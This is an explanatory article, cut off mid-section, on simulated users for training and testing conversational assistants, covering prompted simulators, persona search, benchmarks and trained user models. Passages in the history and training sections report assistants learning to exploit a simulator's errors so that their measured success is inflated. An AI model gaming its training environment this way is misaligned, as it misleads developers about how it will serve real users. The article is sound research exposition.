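# Simulated users for training and evaluating conversational assistants, and how far they can be trusted

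## What a simulated user is and what it is used for

A simulated user, or user simulator, is a program that writes the human's side of a conversation with an assistant, so that developers can train or test the assistant without a human participant. Research groups have built such programs since the late 1990s, at first for spoken systems that booked flights. Today the simulated user and the assistant are both usually language models. A language model writes by repeatedly assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far, and drawing from those probabilities.

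### A refund, seen from both sides

For example, a developer who wants to test an online shop's customer-service assistant might write the simulator a short brief, called the user goal: "You bought a kettle and it arrived cracked. You want the money back on your card, but you will settle for a replacement if the shop refuses." A second passage, the persona, describes someone who is irritable, uses few words, and remembers the email address on the order but not the order number.

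The simulator, playing a customer, opens with "Kettle came cracked, I want a refund." The assistant asks for the order number and gets an email address instead. It looks up the order, finds that the thirty-day refund window closed last week, and offers store credit. The customer says no. The assistant offers a new kettle, and the customer agrees. The simulator then outputs a stopping signal, a fixed string that makes the surrounding software end the conversation and score it.

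| Information | Simulator | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User goal, including the fallback of a replacement | yes | no |
| Persona | yes | no |
| Conversation history (every message so far) | yes | yes |
| The shop's refund policy | no | yes |
| Order record and other tool results | no | yes |

The case is a test because the assistant can learn about the fallback only by asking or by making the offer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer-service assistants, divides the information in the same way. A simulator that mentions the replacement in its first message makes the test easier, although the final outcome looks the same. The result also depends on when the simulated customer stops. If the customer leaves after the offer of store credit, the same assistant fails. Some designs therefore treat stopping as a separate decision. One of the simulators in *UserSimCRS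 v2* (2025), a toolkit for testing conversational recommenders, uses an additional prompt before each turn to decide whether to continue the conversation.

### Notation, and the user as environment

Write $g$ for the user goal, with the persona folded into it, and $h_t$ for the messages exchanged before the user's turn number $t$. The simulator draws the user's turn $u_t$, and the assistant draws its reply $a_t$:

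$$u_t \sim P_U(\,\cdot \mid g, h_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid h_t, u_t).$$

The assistant's side depends only on the history, which by then includes the user's latest message, and not on $g$. If the assistant has tools, its history also includes their results, but the user's history does not. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) writes the user's side in almost the same form. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) conditions on a description of the participant instead of a goal, which is equivalent here.

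A whole conversation of $T$ rounds is a trajectory $\tau = (u_1, a_1, \dots, u_T, a_T)$, and its probability is the product of all the draws:

$$P(\tau \mid g) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_U(u_t \mid g, h_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid h_t, u_t).$$

Half of those factors belong to the user. This has consequences for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error: the assistant tries out replies, and the training procedure makes the ones that led to a higher reward more likely. The reward is a number that scores the result, say 1 if the customer got what the policy allows and 0 otherwise. With $R$ for the reward, training looks for the assistant $\pi$ with the highest average

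$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (P_U,\, \pi)}\big[R(\tau, g)\big],$$

and $P_U$ sits inside the average. Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, make the same point by adding the user's policy to the usual objective, which leaves it out.

In reinforcement learning, the environment is everything outside the learner that determines what situation the learner faces next. Here it includes the shop's order database and the customer. The database always returns the same record for the same query, but the customer's responses vary, and the customer decides whether there is a next turn. Changing $P_U$ may therefore change which assistant is best. For example, if every simulated customer accepts store credit, an assistant that offers only store credit gets the highest possible score.

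### Three jobs

Developers use simulators to generate training conversations, to play the user in tests, and to grade assistants. For training, a simulator can produce transcripts for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It can also talk to the assistant live during reinforcement learning. In a test, the simulator only supplies the user's side of the conversation, and something else, such as a check of the order database, may decide whether the assistant passed.

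Several writers also count grading as user simulation, although it looks less like simulation. A model judge is a language model that scores or compares an assistant's replies in place of a human rater, and Ni and colleagues describe it as simulating how users evaluate answers. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, go further, calling the reward model used in modern assistant training "essentially a user simulator", since it learns from people's preferences and then stands in for them. Neither kind of grader has to write any of a customer's dialogue. In the notation above, a grader supplies $R$ and a conversation partner supplies $P_U$. These are different functions, so matching one to people does not constrain the other. For example, a model could phrase complaints exactly as customers do and still give high scores to answers that customers would find useless.

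Generating training data and testing an assistant also place different requirements on a simulator. For training, Bernard and Balog ask that the simulator act as real users would in the same situation. For testing, they ask that the assistant's measured performance with simulated users be within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of its performance with real ones. Ranking two assistants correctly is a weaker requirement. Suppose two assistants succeed with real users 10% and 20% of the time. One simulator gives success rates of 5% and 80%, and another gives 15% and 25%. Both rank the assistants correctly, but only the second gives a usable estimate of how good they are.

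Bernard and Balog then checked whether a simulator that does well on one objective does well on the other. From five collections of recorded dialogues, they derived five conversational agents, each with its own population of reference users, and compared four simulators with each population. They measured similarity of behaviour by the choice of next action and by the overlap of whole action sequences. In six of the ten comparisons, the ranking of simulators by behaviour conflicted with their ranking by accuracy of the success rate. For one agent, one simulator behaved more like the reference users than another did on both measures, but its success rate differed from theirs by 0.796 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.197 for the other simulator.

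Part of that gap comes from the experiment's design. Most of the dialogues had no record of success, so the experimenters assigned one using a formula with hand-chosen weights. Each simulator's patience and attitude affected the formula's result but not the simulator's actions, so two simulators could act alike and have quite different success results. The experiment is good evidence that the two objectives can diverge, but poor evidence of how often they do with language models.

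In the more recent *ARGUS*, Zheng and colleagues built a simulator that keeps an explicit list of what the user still has to say, and compared it with a plainly prompted one on the same large model. At a simulated airline desk, the simulator with the list scored 87.0% for faithful, rule-abiding behaviour, against 75.1% for the other, but the assistant completed fewer tasks with it (42.4% against 47.2%). At a retail desk, both figures were higher with the list. Zheng and colleagues argue that task success is a poor measure of a simulator because a user who reveals constraints too early, or invents details, can steer the assistant to success, as in the kettle example. The behaviour scores should be treated with some caution because the model that assigned them also played the assistant.

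Training and testing call for different kinds of simulator. Balog and Zhai argue that training data need to resemble real data in their overall distribution, and that it matters little whether anyone can explain how the simulator produced them. A tester has more use for a simulator with adjustable settings, such as one for making the customer steadily less patient.

### Why replace people at all

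The plainest reason to use a simulator is that user studies take time and money, and a small company or a university group may struggle to recruit a representative sample. User studies are also hard to repeat because participants get tired and learn the system as they go. A simulator can put the same complaint about a kettle to last month's assistant and to this month's, a hundred times each. The wording will vary between runs, but the goal and the persona stay fixed.

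Developers can also watch real customers use a live system. This yields plenty of reliable data but, as Balog and Zhai point out, it exposes those customers to any faults in a new version. Old logs avoid that risk, but they only record how people reacted to the system in use at the time. If last year's assistant never offered replacements, developers cannot learn from its logs how customers respond to that offer.

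Real users are still needed. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems on the Web*, place simulation in the middle of the process, to narrow down the candidates before real users try the best of them. They add that a simulator need not be perfect to compare systems, as long as it captures the relative differences between them. That is reasonable if the simulator's faults affect every system about equally, but it fails when one system has learned to exploit those faults, a problem researchers ran into two decades ago.

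### Simulators before language models

The early work came out of reinforcement learning for spoken dialogue systems, where data was extremely scarce. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) mentions a system that distinguished on the order of $10^{87}$ dialogue states, at a time when the available collections held about a thousand annotated conversations. A fixed collection also contains only the strategies that somebody had already tried. The usual remedy was to fit a statistical model of users to the recorded conversations, then train the system against that model for as long as necessary.

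Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed the first such model in 1997. It predicted the user's next act only from the system's last act, so each answer fitted its question, but the conversation often made no sense. In the survey's example, the simulated caller says he is flying from New York and, at the next question, that he is flying to New York. Simulators need a goal to avoid such contradictions. Later models added one as a table of what the user wants, and some also added a simple memory of what the user had already said.

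*Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, by Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, showed how much the choice of model matters by training a flight-booking system against three simulators in turn. All three were fitted to the same 697 conversations between 97 people and four hand-built systems. A system earned points for each travel detail it obtained and confirmed, and lost one point for every action it took. The strategy trained with the crude 1997 model scored 129.9 when tested with that same model, well above the best hand-built system at 108.2. When tested with a better simulator, one that had a goal and a memory, it scored 62.9.

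This happened because the crude model tended to answer even when the system repeated a detail without asking anything, so the strategy learned to repeat details and wait. The better simulator mostly stayed silent, and the conversation stalled. Strategies trained with the better simulators still worked with the crude one. But all three strategies learned to open by asking for all four travel details at once, because none of the simulators reflected how people react to being asked so many questions together. The evaluation also used only simulators, with no new callers.

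*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) describes a simulated user designed for cases with no training data. The simulated user's goal consists of constraints (for example, a bar serving beer in the centre) and requests (its name, address and phone number). Its agenda is a stack of things still to say, with the goodbye at the bottom. At each turn, the simulator takes one or more items off the top. If the system proposes a wine bar, the simulator adds a correction to the top of the stack and says "No, beer please!" before returning to the rest. The conversation ends when only the goodbye remains.

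The group trained a tourist-information system on 60,000 of these simulated conversations, then had 40 people try it. The system found a correct venue in 145 of 160 conversations, even though the speech recogniser got about three words in ten wrong. So a simulator whose probabilities are set by hand, rather than learned from recorded conversations, can be realistic enough to train a system that works for people, at least on a narrow task where every request has an answer. The group reports no rival system from the same trial, so it is unclear how much better a system trained with a more lifelike simulator would have done.

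Later work, such as *MUSE* (2026), often classes agenda-based simulation as a method based on hand-written rules. Balog and Zhai object to this in their book *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), arguing that the agenda is a probabilistic framework, whatever a given developer puts into it. In practice, many developers did put in rules. In *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016), Li, Lipton and colleagues built an agenda-based simulator of users booking cinema tickets, with goals taken from 280 labelled conversations. The simulator also judged whether the assistant succeeded, which meant answering all the user's questions and booking the right tickets within the turn limit. A conversation counted as a failure even if the assistant correctly said that no such tickets existed, but Li, Lipton and colleagues thought this made little difference when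 comparing algorithms.

Li and colleagues considered rules safer than a simulator learned from data. An assistant in training can exploit a learned simulator's errors, which may make the assistant's measured success misleadingly high. That risk remains, but rules take expert labour for every new domain, and they can make a simulated user as unrealistically obliging as the flight-booking callers were.

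Language models removed most of that labour. Older simulators chose from a short menu of acts, but a language model given a paragraph of instructions can write anything a customer might type, even in a domain nobody prepared it for. Most developers prompt an existing assistant to play the customer. That assistant has been instruction-tuned, meaning trained on requests paired with good responses so that it does what it is asked. As a result, it tends to write tidy, helpful prose, which is not how most people write to a shop. This mismatch is why *Flipping the Dialogue* (2026) and related work train models to be users. The agenda has also returned. In *ARGUS*, a language model keeps the 2007 stack up to date and then writes the user's next message from it.

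## Prompting a language model to play a user

The quickest way to build a simulated user is to instruct an existing language model to play the part. This kind of role-play simulator needs no training, because the developer puts everything into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The middle column of this table, read from top to bottom, would be a complete prompt for the customer with the cracked kettle.

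| Part | Text of the prompt | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| User goal | You bought a kettle and it arrived cracked. You want the money back on your card. You will settle for a replacement. | Which outcomes the customer accepts |
| Persona | You are short-tempered and typing on your phone. Write one short sentence at a time. | Tone and message length |
| Knowledge | You know the email address on the order but not the order number. If the assistant asks for anything not given here, say you do not have it. | Which questions the customer can answer |
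| Disclosure | Give only what the assistant's last message calls for. Do not mention a replacement until the shop has refused a refund. | When each fact comes out |
| Stopping | Once the shop has confirmed a refund or a replacement, or has refused both, write only the word FINISHED. | When the software ends the chat and scores it |

### The parts of the prompt

These rules resemble those in the *τ-bench* prompt, which *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) reprints and builds on. The *τ-bench* prompt also instructs the simulator to put the goal in its own words instead of copying it.

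Benchmark designers can write user goals by hand or have a model extract them from logged conversations. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the first ten messages of a real conversation and had it describe the user's problem and what would count as solving it. The resulting goals come from real people. However, people often work out what they want while reading the replies, and this simulator starts with requirements that the person may not have mentioned until the ninth message.

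Developers often have a model write the personas too, which can produce a population unlike the real one. Ahmad, Hillmann and Möller (2025), in *Simulating User Diversity in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models*, asked two OpenAI models for 100 prospective students each, to test a chatbot about degree programmes in Berlin. The prompt asked for diverse users in realistic proportions and included a running count of the users so far. All 100 of GPT-4o's personas were applying for a master's degree, and 61 were women. The reasoning model o1 produced a mixture of degrees, with 45 women and 45 men. At the real university, 65.2% of students are men, so both sets had too few men, though o1's was closer.

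The knowledge rule is meant to stop the simulator from inventing details. If the simulator makes up an order number, the assistant will search for an order that does not exist, and the test will record a failure that the assistant did not cause. The disclosure rule in *τ-bench* is a general one that tells the simulator to reveal only what the current step needs, so the simulator has to judge what that is. A specific rule, such as the one about the replacement, leaves less to judgement, but somebody has to write one for every case.

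A simulator can end a conversation too early, and the error is easy to miss. In one of Shim and colleagues' examples, the assistant reads back the details of a flight and asks for confirmation. The simulator says yes and adds the stopping signal to the same message, so the conversation ends before the assistant can book anything. A simulator may also accept a result too easily. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) includes a case where the user wanted image files and the assistant produced none, yet the simulated user called the result "perfect".

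### Making the customer harder to serve

With a prompt like this, most models play a patient and forthcoming customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this an "easy mode" that inflates assistants' success rates. The obvious remedy is to describe a more difficult person in the prompt. Shim and colleagues compared this baseline with a design that uses extra model calls and ordinary code to alter a cooperative simulator's messages.

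The simulated customer's four behaviours come from marketing research and from logs of people using chatbots. To create requests that the assistant cannot meet, a model reads the list of available tools and adds three impossible requests to the customer's goal, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option. For tangents, a model writes a remark in the voice of a randomly drawn persona and merges it into the customer's message. If the assistant ignores the remark, the customer complains. The customer becomes more likely to have an impatient outburst each time the assistant reports a failure, or has all the information it needs and still has not finished. After the first outburst, the customer stays sarcastic. For incomplete messages, the system rewrites the customer's words in the style of terse real messages or cuts them off at a random point.

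A customer like this might never say what the assistant needs to know, which would make the task impossible. To prevent that, the system splits the goal into facts and tracks which ones the customer has mentioned. A fact lost in a cut-off message still counts as unmentioned. If the simulator tries to end the conversation before stating every fact, another model call adds the missing ones to its message, and a further check removes a stopping signal that comes too early. Shim and colleagues reran any conversation that still omitted something. In a sample of 1,230 conversations, 37 were flagged for an omission, about half of them by mistake.

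They tested five assistants on 89 travel-booking tasks from MultiWOZ, an older dialogue collection, and 157 tasks from *τ-bench*, running each task four times. Tangents lowered success the most, by an average of 29.1% relative to the cooperative customer. The loss varied widely by assistant. On MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate fell only from 92.7% to 89.3%, while the smaller of two Qwen models fell from 48.3% to 27.2%. Impatient customers made every assistant apologise more, and apologies use up steps in a test that allows only thirty. Even so, the weakest assistant did slightly better on MultiWOZ with impatient customers than with cooperative ones.

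Describing the behaviours in the prompt had much less effect. When the customer combined tangents with incomplete messages, GPT-4.1-mini completed 87.6% of the MultiWOZ tasks with the prompt-only simulator and 76.1% with the full system. The full system was harder in five of the six combinations on that benchmark. Human annotators found its behaviour more realistic in about 70% of paired comparisons, but they were comparing two simulators, so the result does not show how close either comes to a real customer. The guarantee that the simulated customer will reveal every fact is unrealistic, since real customers sometimes leave without giving a necessary detail. It is sensible for measuring the assistant's skill, because failures can then fairly be attributed to the assistant, but it will miss failures caused by the customer.

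### Searching for human-like personas

Shim and colleagues decided in advance what a difficult customer does. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra and colleagues (2026) instead searched automatically for instructions that make a simulator resemble recorded users. Their method, Persona Policies, leaves the benchmark's prompt unchanged and appends a passage on how the customer communicates.

A short program writes these passages. It contains a list of traits and two prompts. The first prompt asks a model to describe a varied group of people, and the second expands each description into detailed instructions. The search runs the program on a few tasks, lets each simulated customer talk to an assistant, and scores the conversations. A language model then reads the scores and some excerpts and edits the program. This cycle repeats up to 70 times. An archive keeps the best program of each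 kind so that the search does not settle on a single style.

The score depends on a "fingerprint" of 19 numbers calculated from the user's messages, including words per message, politeness and how often the user objects. A classifier trained on real conversations and on conversations with the default simulator estimates the probability that a fingerprint belongs to a person. A second measure checks whether the personas cover the range of real users. Let $F$ be the fingerprints of the personas on one task, $H$ those of the real users, and $d$ the average distance between two real users. Then

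$$\mathrm{err} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\min_{f \in F}\lVert h-f\rVert + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\min_{h \in H}\lVert f-h\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{coverage} = 1-\min\!\Big(1, \frac{\mathrm{err}}{2d}\Big).$$

The first sum is large when some real users have no similar persona, and the second is large when some personas resemble nobody. The search maximises a weighted average of coverage and the classifier's probability. These are the results for the retail desk of *τ²-bench*, a successor to *τ-bench*, with a Qwen model as the customer:

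| Customer | Average probability of being human | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Default simulator | 0.107 | 0.046 |
| Ten personas from a single model call | 0.291 | 0.100 |
| Personas after the search | 0.784 | 0.602 |
| Real people | 0.953 | 0.614 |

Sixteen annotators then read retail conversations, this time with a DeepSeek model as the simulator. They judged the customer to be human in 80.4% of cases with the new personas, 80.0% with real people and 46.5% with the default simulator.

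Short messages may explain much of that near-tie. The default simulator averaged 54.6 words per message, the new personas 11.4 and real people 9.2, and the two features that the classifier relied on most were the share of very short messages and the average length. Chopra and colleagues also repeated the search after replacing the 19 features with text embeddings, which represent the content of messages as lists of numbers. The probability of being human again rose sharply, to 0.70. But the embeddings separated real people from every simulator so completely that the second sum in the formula became useless, and the team dropped it. The personas therefore pass for people with a casual reader and on the chosen features, but the content of their messages still distinguishes them from real people.

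Adding a persona may also change the task. According to the appended passage, the persona affects how the customer communicates, not what the customer wants. But Chopra and colleagues' example program calls for a piece of information that the customer should "forget" or "lose". In one sample, a customer who wants to exchange a jacket for a red one with a half zip is told to forget the half zip. Without a tracker like the one Shim and colleagues use, the assistant may fail because it never learned what the customer wanted.

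In the most useful test, 36 people held 239 chats with two assistants. Chopra and colleagues had fine-tuned one on conversations with the default simulator and the other on the same amount of data from a mixture that included the new personas. The assistant trained with the personas succeeded 36.4% of the time and the other 29.5%. The abstract reports this gain of about seven percentage points as 23%, which is the relative increase. With roughly 120 chats per assistant, a gap of that size could easily be chance, although a comparison within tasks found that training with the personas about doubled the odds of success. Participants reported unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats with the persona-trained assistant and 18.6% with the other. They also saw one cooperative and one resistant suggestion card after each reply, so the study's design partly shaped their behaviour.

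### Profiles from real users, and exaggerated directions

Zhu and colleagues based their personas on individual people, using GPT-4o to write a profile for each of 7,275 users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. A profile holds up to fifteen commands, such as to leave off the full stop in one-line replies, each with examples from that person's messages to show how strong the habit is. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) also gives the simulator written commands, but derives them from a learned numerical representation of the user, so it can produce users who are not in the collection.

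To test the profiles, Zhu and colleagues re-created 600 real conversations twice, once from the goal alone and once with the profile added. A GPT-4o judge then compared each version with the original on five aspects. Adding the profile raised the average match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge accounted for most of the first average, because the judge found a match on it 93.3% of the time with the goal alone. On the other four aspects, which cover manner, writing style, sharing of information and pacing, match rates rose from between 6% and 8% to between 26% and 39%.

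The profiles help a good deal, but on those four aspects the simulator still usually fails to match the user it imitates. Some of the gain may come from leakage, because in 150 of the 600 cases the profile came entirely from the conversation under test. Zhu and colleagues removed the quoted examples in those cases but kept the commands.

Some *τ-bench* tasks include handwritten persona directions such as "You are extremely distraught". In response, GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset, while Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, added stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears. With such directions in the prompts, GPT-5-mini's average message grew from 514 to 1,218 characters and its rate of frustrated language rose from 2.1% to 16.7%, while GPT-4o's rate rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%. The same prompt therefore produces different customer behavior depending on the model, so two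 benchmark scores are not comparable if the simulators ran on different models.

The stage directions also affect the assistant's score. With GPT-4.1 as the assistant in every run, removing them raised success on retail tasks for all six simulator models, from an average of 61.4% to 68.4%. The average on airline tasks hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues interpret the retail result as evidence that the directions made the tasks artificially difficult. That is plausible given the directions, but a customer who was actually distraught would also be harder to serve than a calm one, and the experiment included no distraught people for comparison.

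Adding the real profiles to the neutral tasks lowered average success by 3.2 points at the airline desk and 3.5 at the retail desk, with large differences between simulator models. In one failure, the neutral version of a customer had named the two bookings to cancel. The same customer with a terse profile left out which ones and told the assistant to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the assistant cancelled four instead of two.

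### The model knows too much

Leaving a fact such as an order number out of the prompt prevents the simulator from revealing it, but a prompt cannot remove what the model learned in training. For example, *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* describes a person who asked for a small Windows program to display a crosshair over a video game and expected something that worked. The simulated user instead helped the assistant debug the program.

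Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" Is Not Enough*, measured this excess knowledge with a Norwegian reading test of 156 texts and 750 questions, for which they had 71,789 answers from 2,359 pupils in grades four to six. They asked six models to answer as a typical pupil aged ten or eleven would, and told them that the pupil might not always be correct. Each simulated pupil received the same questions as a real one. The real pupils averaged 68.7%, while the models averaged between 95.6% and 98.5%.

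The models also got the spread of scores wrong. Balog and Bakken compared distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and increases as they differ more. The divergence between two halves of the group of real pupils was 0.006, while the divergence between the models and the pupils ranged from 0.634 to 0.773. Random guessing, at 0.518, was closer to the pupils than any of the models. The newest and most capable model was the furthest away, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that a more capable model is not necessarily a more faithful user.

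Describing a below-average student in the prompt had little effect on one of two models, and the other still did not match the pupils' distribution. Balog and Bakken had more success by limiting the information available to the model. The model first reads the text and writes down at most four facts. The software then deletes the text, and the model answers from the facts alone. They based the limit of four on research on working memory rather than fitting it to the pupils' scores. With Llama 3.3 70B, the gap in average score shrank from 27.9 points to 3.7, and the divergence fell from 0.679 to 0.093.

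The simulated pupils still found different questions hard from those the real pupils did. Question difficulty for one half of the real pupils correlated at 0.895 with difficulty for the other half. Between real pupils and those simulated by the four-fact method with Llama, the correlation was 0.301, below the 0.409 of random guessing. A variant that picks two facts after seeing the question reached 0.455, but its average score was still 23.8 points away from the real pupils'. Dropping facts at random worked about as well as keeping the most important ones. Balog and Bakken therefore claim only that limiting the amount of information brings the results closer to those of pupils, not that the method reproduces how a child reads.

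Their result seems to conflict with the 93.3% match in technical knowledge that Zhu and colleagues report, but the two studies measured different things. A judge reading a chat sees a user's vocabulary and the depth of the questions, and a knowledgeable person can ask a simple question. A test with known answers measures what the simulator can do, so it is stronger evidence of what the simulator knows. It is less clear how much the excess knowledge matters when a simulated customer only wants a refund, but it matters much more when the simulator plays a pupil using a tutoring system or a user who is supposed to overlook an assistant's mistake.

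### What a prompt can set

A prompt can directly set the goal, the private facts and the form of the stopping signal. Omitting a fact from the prompt ensures that the simulator does not have it. Habits are harder to set because a written description gives no exact amount. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reproduces part of a user profile from the SimulatorArena benchmark, which describes interaction style on 16 dimensions. The profile describes a user who "occasionally seeks clarification" and "frequently expresses uncertainty". The model has to turn those adverbs into rates, and different models are likely to do this differently, as they did with "extremely distraught".

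Stronger wording in the prompt does not reliably help. Zhu and colleagues told their simulator not to clean up a user's messy writing, and its writing style still matched the real user's in only 26.2% of cases. A developer can implement some habits in code rather than in the prompt, as Shim and colleagues did by cutting messages at random points and raising the probability of an outburst after each failure. Code can apply a given rate exactly, but the developer needs records of real users to choose the rate.

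## Training a user model on logged conversations

Developers train a user model by adjusting a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts what real users wrote in recorded conversations. Much of this work uses *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of a million conversations with over 2.5 million turns. Participants agreed to share their transcripts in return for free access to ChatGPT.

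### From a log to training examples

Logs need cleaning before training because they repeat the same prompt templates, and a model trained on them will learn to reproduce the templates. *Flipping the Dialogue*, which trained the user model UserLM-8b, started from WildChat's 478,498 English conversations and kept 384,336 after removing near-duplicates. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) cleaned more strictly. It kept only English conversations that a moderation filter had not flagged as toxic, which left 284,168. It then dropped more than half of these because their opening message contained a repeated ten-word sequence, leaving 135,901.

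Logs do not record what each user wanted, so a model has to infer it. For UserLM-8b, GPT-4o summarised the user's goal from each whole conversation, guided by three handwritten examples. The summaries were deliberately general because, in early trials, a simulator trained without a goal was hard to direct towards a task, and one given every detail repeated the details.

The next step cuts each conversation into training examples. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, did this with conversations in which paid participants answered multiple-choice questions with an assistant's help. One question asks which of four numbers does not round to 500 at the nearest hundred. Suppose a participant sends three messages about it and then chooses option D, 559. That conversation yields four examples:

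| Example | What the model receives | What it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question | The participant's first message |
| 2 | The question, the first message and its reply | The second message |
| 3 | The question, the first two messages and their replies | The third message |
| 4 | The question and the whole conversation | "Answer: D" |

A conversation with $k$ user messages gives $k+1$ examples: one for the opening, $k-1$ for the later messages and one for the final answer. UserLM-8b's training data follow the same count, with a special end marker in place of the answer. The 343,951 conversations in its training set produced 1,047,930 examples, or about three each, so the average conversation had only about two user messages. Roughly a third of the examples therefore train the model to open a conversation, another third train it to end one, and only the remaining third show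 a person replying to an assistant.

Training then looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the examples. Naous and colleagues give the standard form. With the user goal $g$ and the end marker included, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(g,\tau)}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T+1}\log P_\theta(u_t \mid g, h_t)\Big],$$

where the average runs over the logged conversations and $u_{T+1}$ is the end marker. A term is small when the model gave a high probability to what the person actually wrote. The assistant's replies appear in the history $h_t$ as context, but the model gets no credit for predicting them. Ordinary assistant training applies the same loss to the other half of the conversation.

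### UserLM-8b

The UserLM team trained two models, with one billion and eight billion weights, from Llama base models, which have learned to continue all kinds of text but have not been trained as assistants. Training the larger model took 227 hours on four graphics processors.

The team first measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word). A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. On 8,011 conversations from PRISM, a dataset not used in training, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.42. The assistant version of the same Llama model, prompted to play a user, had a perplexity of 36.29.

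Six further tests compared the simulators' behaviour. Where possible, the team calculated the same figure for real people in PRISM.

| Test | GPT-4o, prompted | UserLM-8b | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Overlap with the wording of the goal | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending where the real user ended (F1 score) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
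| A detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Staying in the user's role | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
| Keeping to the goal when offered another topic | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |

The F1 score, here out of 100, combines the share of the simulator's endings that were right with the share of real endings it predicted. GPT-4o almost never ended the conversation where the real person had. In the role test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it is unsure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o answered about six times in ten, acting as the assistant instead of the user.

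The detector was tested only on opening messages of 50 to 200 tokens, so its result may not hold for the many real messages that are much shorter. The last two rows have no human figure for comparison. A score near 100% there shows that the simulator is reliable, which is useful to a developer, but people might score lower, since a real person might well guess at an answer or accept a change of topic.

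Two model comparisons in *Flipping the Dialogue* support the paper's later, more cautious claim that a stronger assistant is not necessarily a better simulator, rather than the abstract's claim that better assistants make worse ones. The 8B Llama assistant predicted human messages less well than the 1B one and left the user's role more often, but it kept to its goal better. GPT-4o stayed in role far less often than the smaller GPT-4o-mini (38.9% against 80.2%), but its openings were more varied and it copied less from the goal. Across the six tests, GPT-4o did better on three and worse on three.

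GPT-4o, as the assistant, then attempted 65 tasks, each a maths word problem or a short Python program, with ten conversations per task. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. UserLM-8b varied its pace more than GPT-4o did as the user, with conversations averaging from 2.1 to 6.7 turns depending on the task, and it often reworded requirements it had already given. It also added demands of its own, such as a name for the function or a ban on certain built-in commands, in 43.8% of conversations, compared with 1.1% when GPT-4o played the user.

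The team interprets the lower score as a more realistic estimate of how the assistant would do with people. That may be right, but nobody had people attempt the same 65 tasks. UserLM-8b also conveyed only about 76% of the pieces of information in the goal, compared with 84.7% for GPT-4o, so the assistant may have scored lower partly because it lacked information it needed. Real users leave things out too, but without a human comparison we can't tell whether they leave out as much.

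In *ChatBench*, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on participants' conversations about 237 questions, then had it play the user in conversations with two assistants about 159 others. They compared how often simulated and real users answered each question correctly. Fine-tuning raised the correlation between the two rates from 0.41 to 0.63 when the assistant was GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 when it was a small Llama model. Before fine-tuning, the simulator could not reproduce people's mistakes and greatly overestimated how often they succeeded.

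With the Llama assistant, however, a method without a simulated user did nearly as well. Giving the assistant the full question and taking its answer produced a correlation of 0.61. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage was clearer with GPT-4o, where the same method produced a correlation of 0.49.

### What imitation of text misses

The loss treats every token alike. Suppose a real customer wrote "No, I won't take store credit." A model that predicts every word well except "won't" has a low loss, but the customer it simulates accepts the offer. The loss can also be high when the model gets the meaning right, because "bad idea" and "not a good start" express the same opinion but share no words.

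Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, found that models trained only to imitate replies picked up users' tone but often took the opposite side. Their own method has the model describe the user's state of mind as well as write the reply. The description covers six aspects: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and manner of communicating. During training, the model receives a user profile and something to respond to, such as a news report, and writes several candidate descriptions of one aspect. A model judge compares the candidates with what the person really wrote and gives each a score $r_i$ from 0 to 1. Training makes a candidate more or less likely according to

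$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. This form of reinforcement learning is called GRPO, and most of the methods below use it. The judge also scores complete replies, but scoring the aspects separately tells the model what it got wrong. A single overall score could be the same for a reply with the right stance and the wrong emotion as for one with the reverse.

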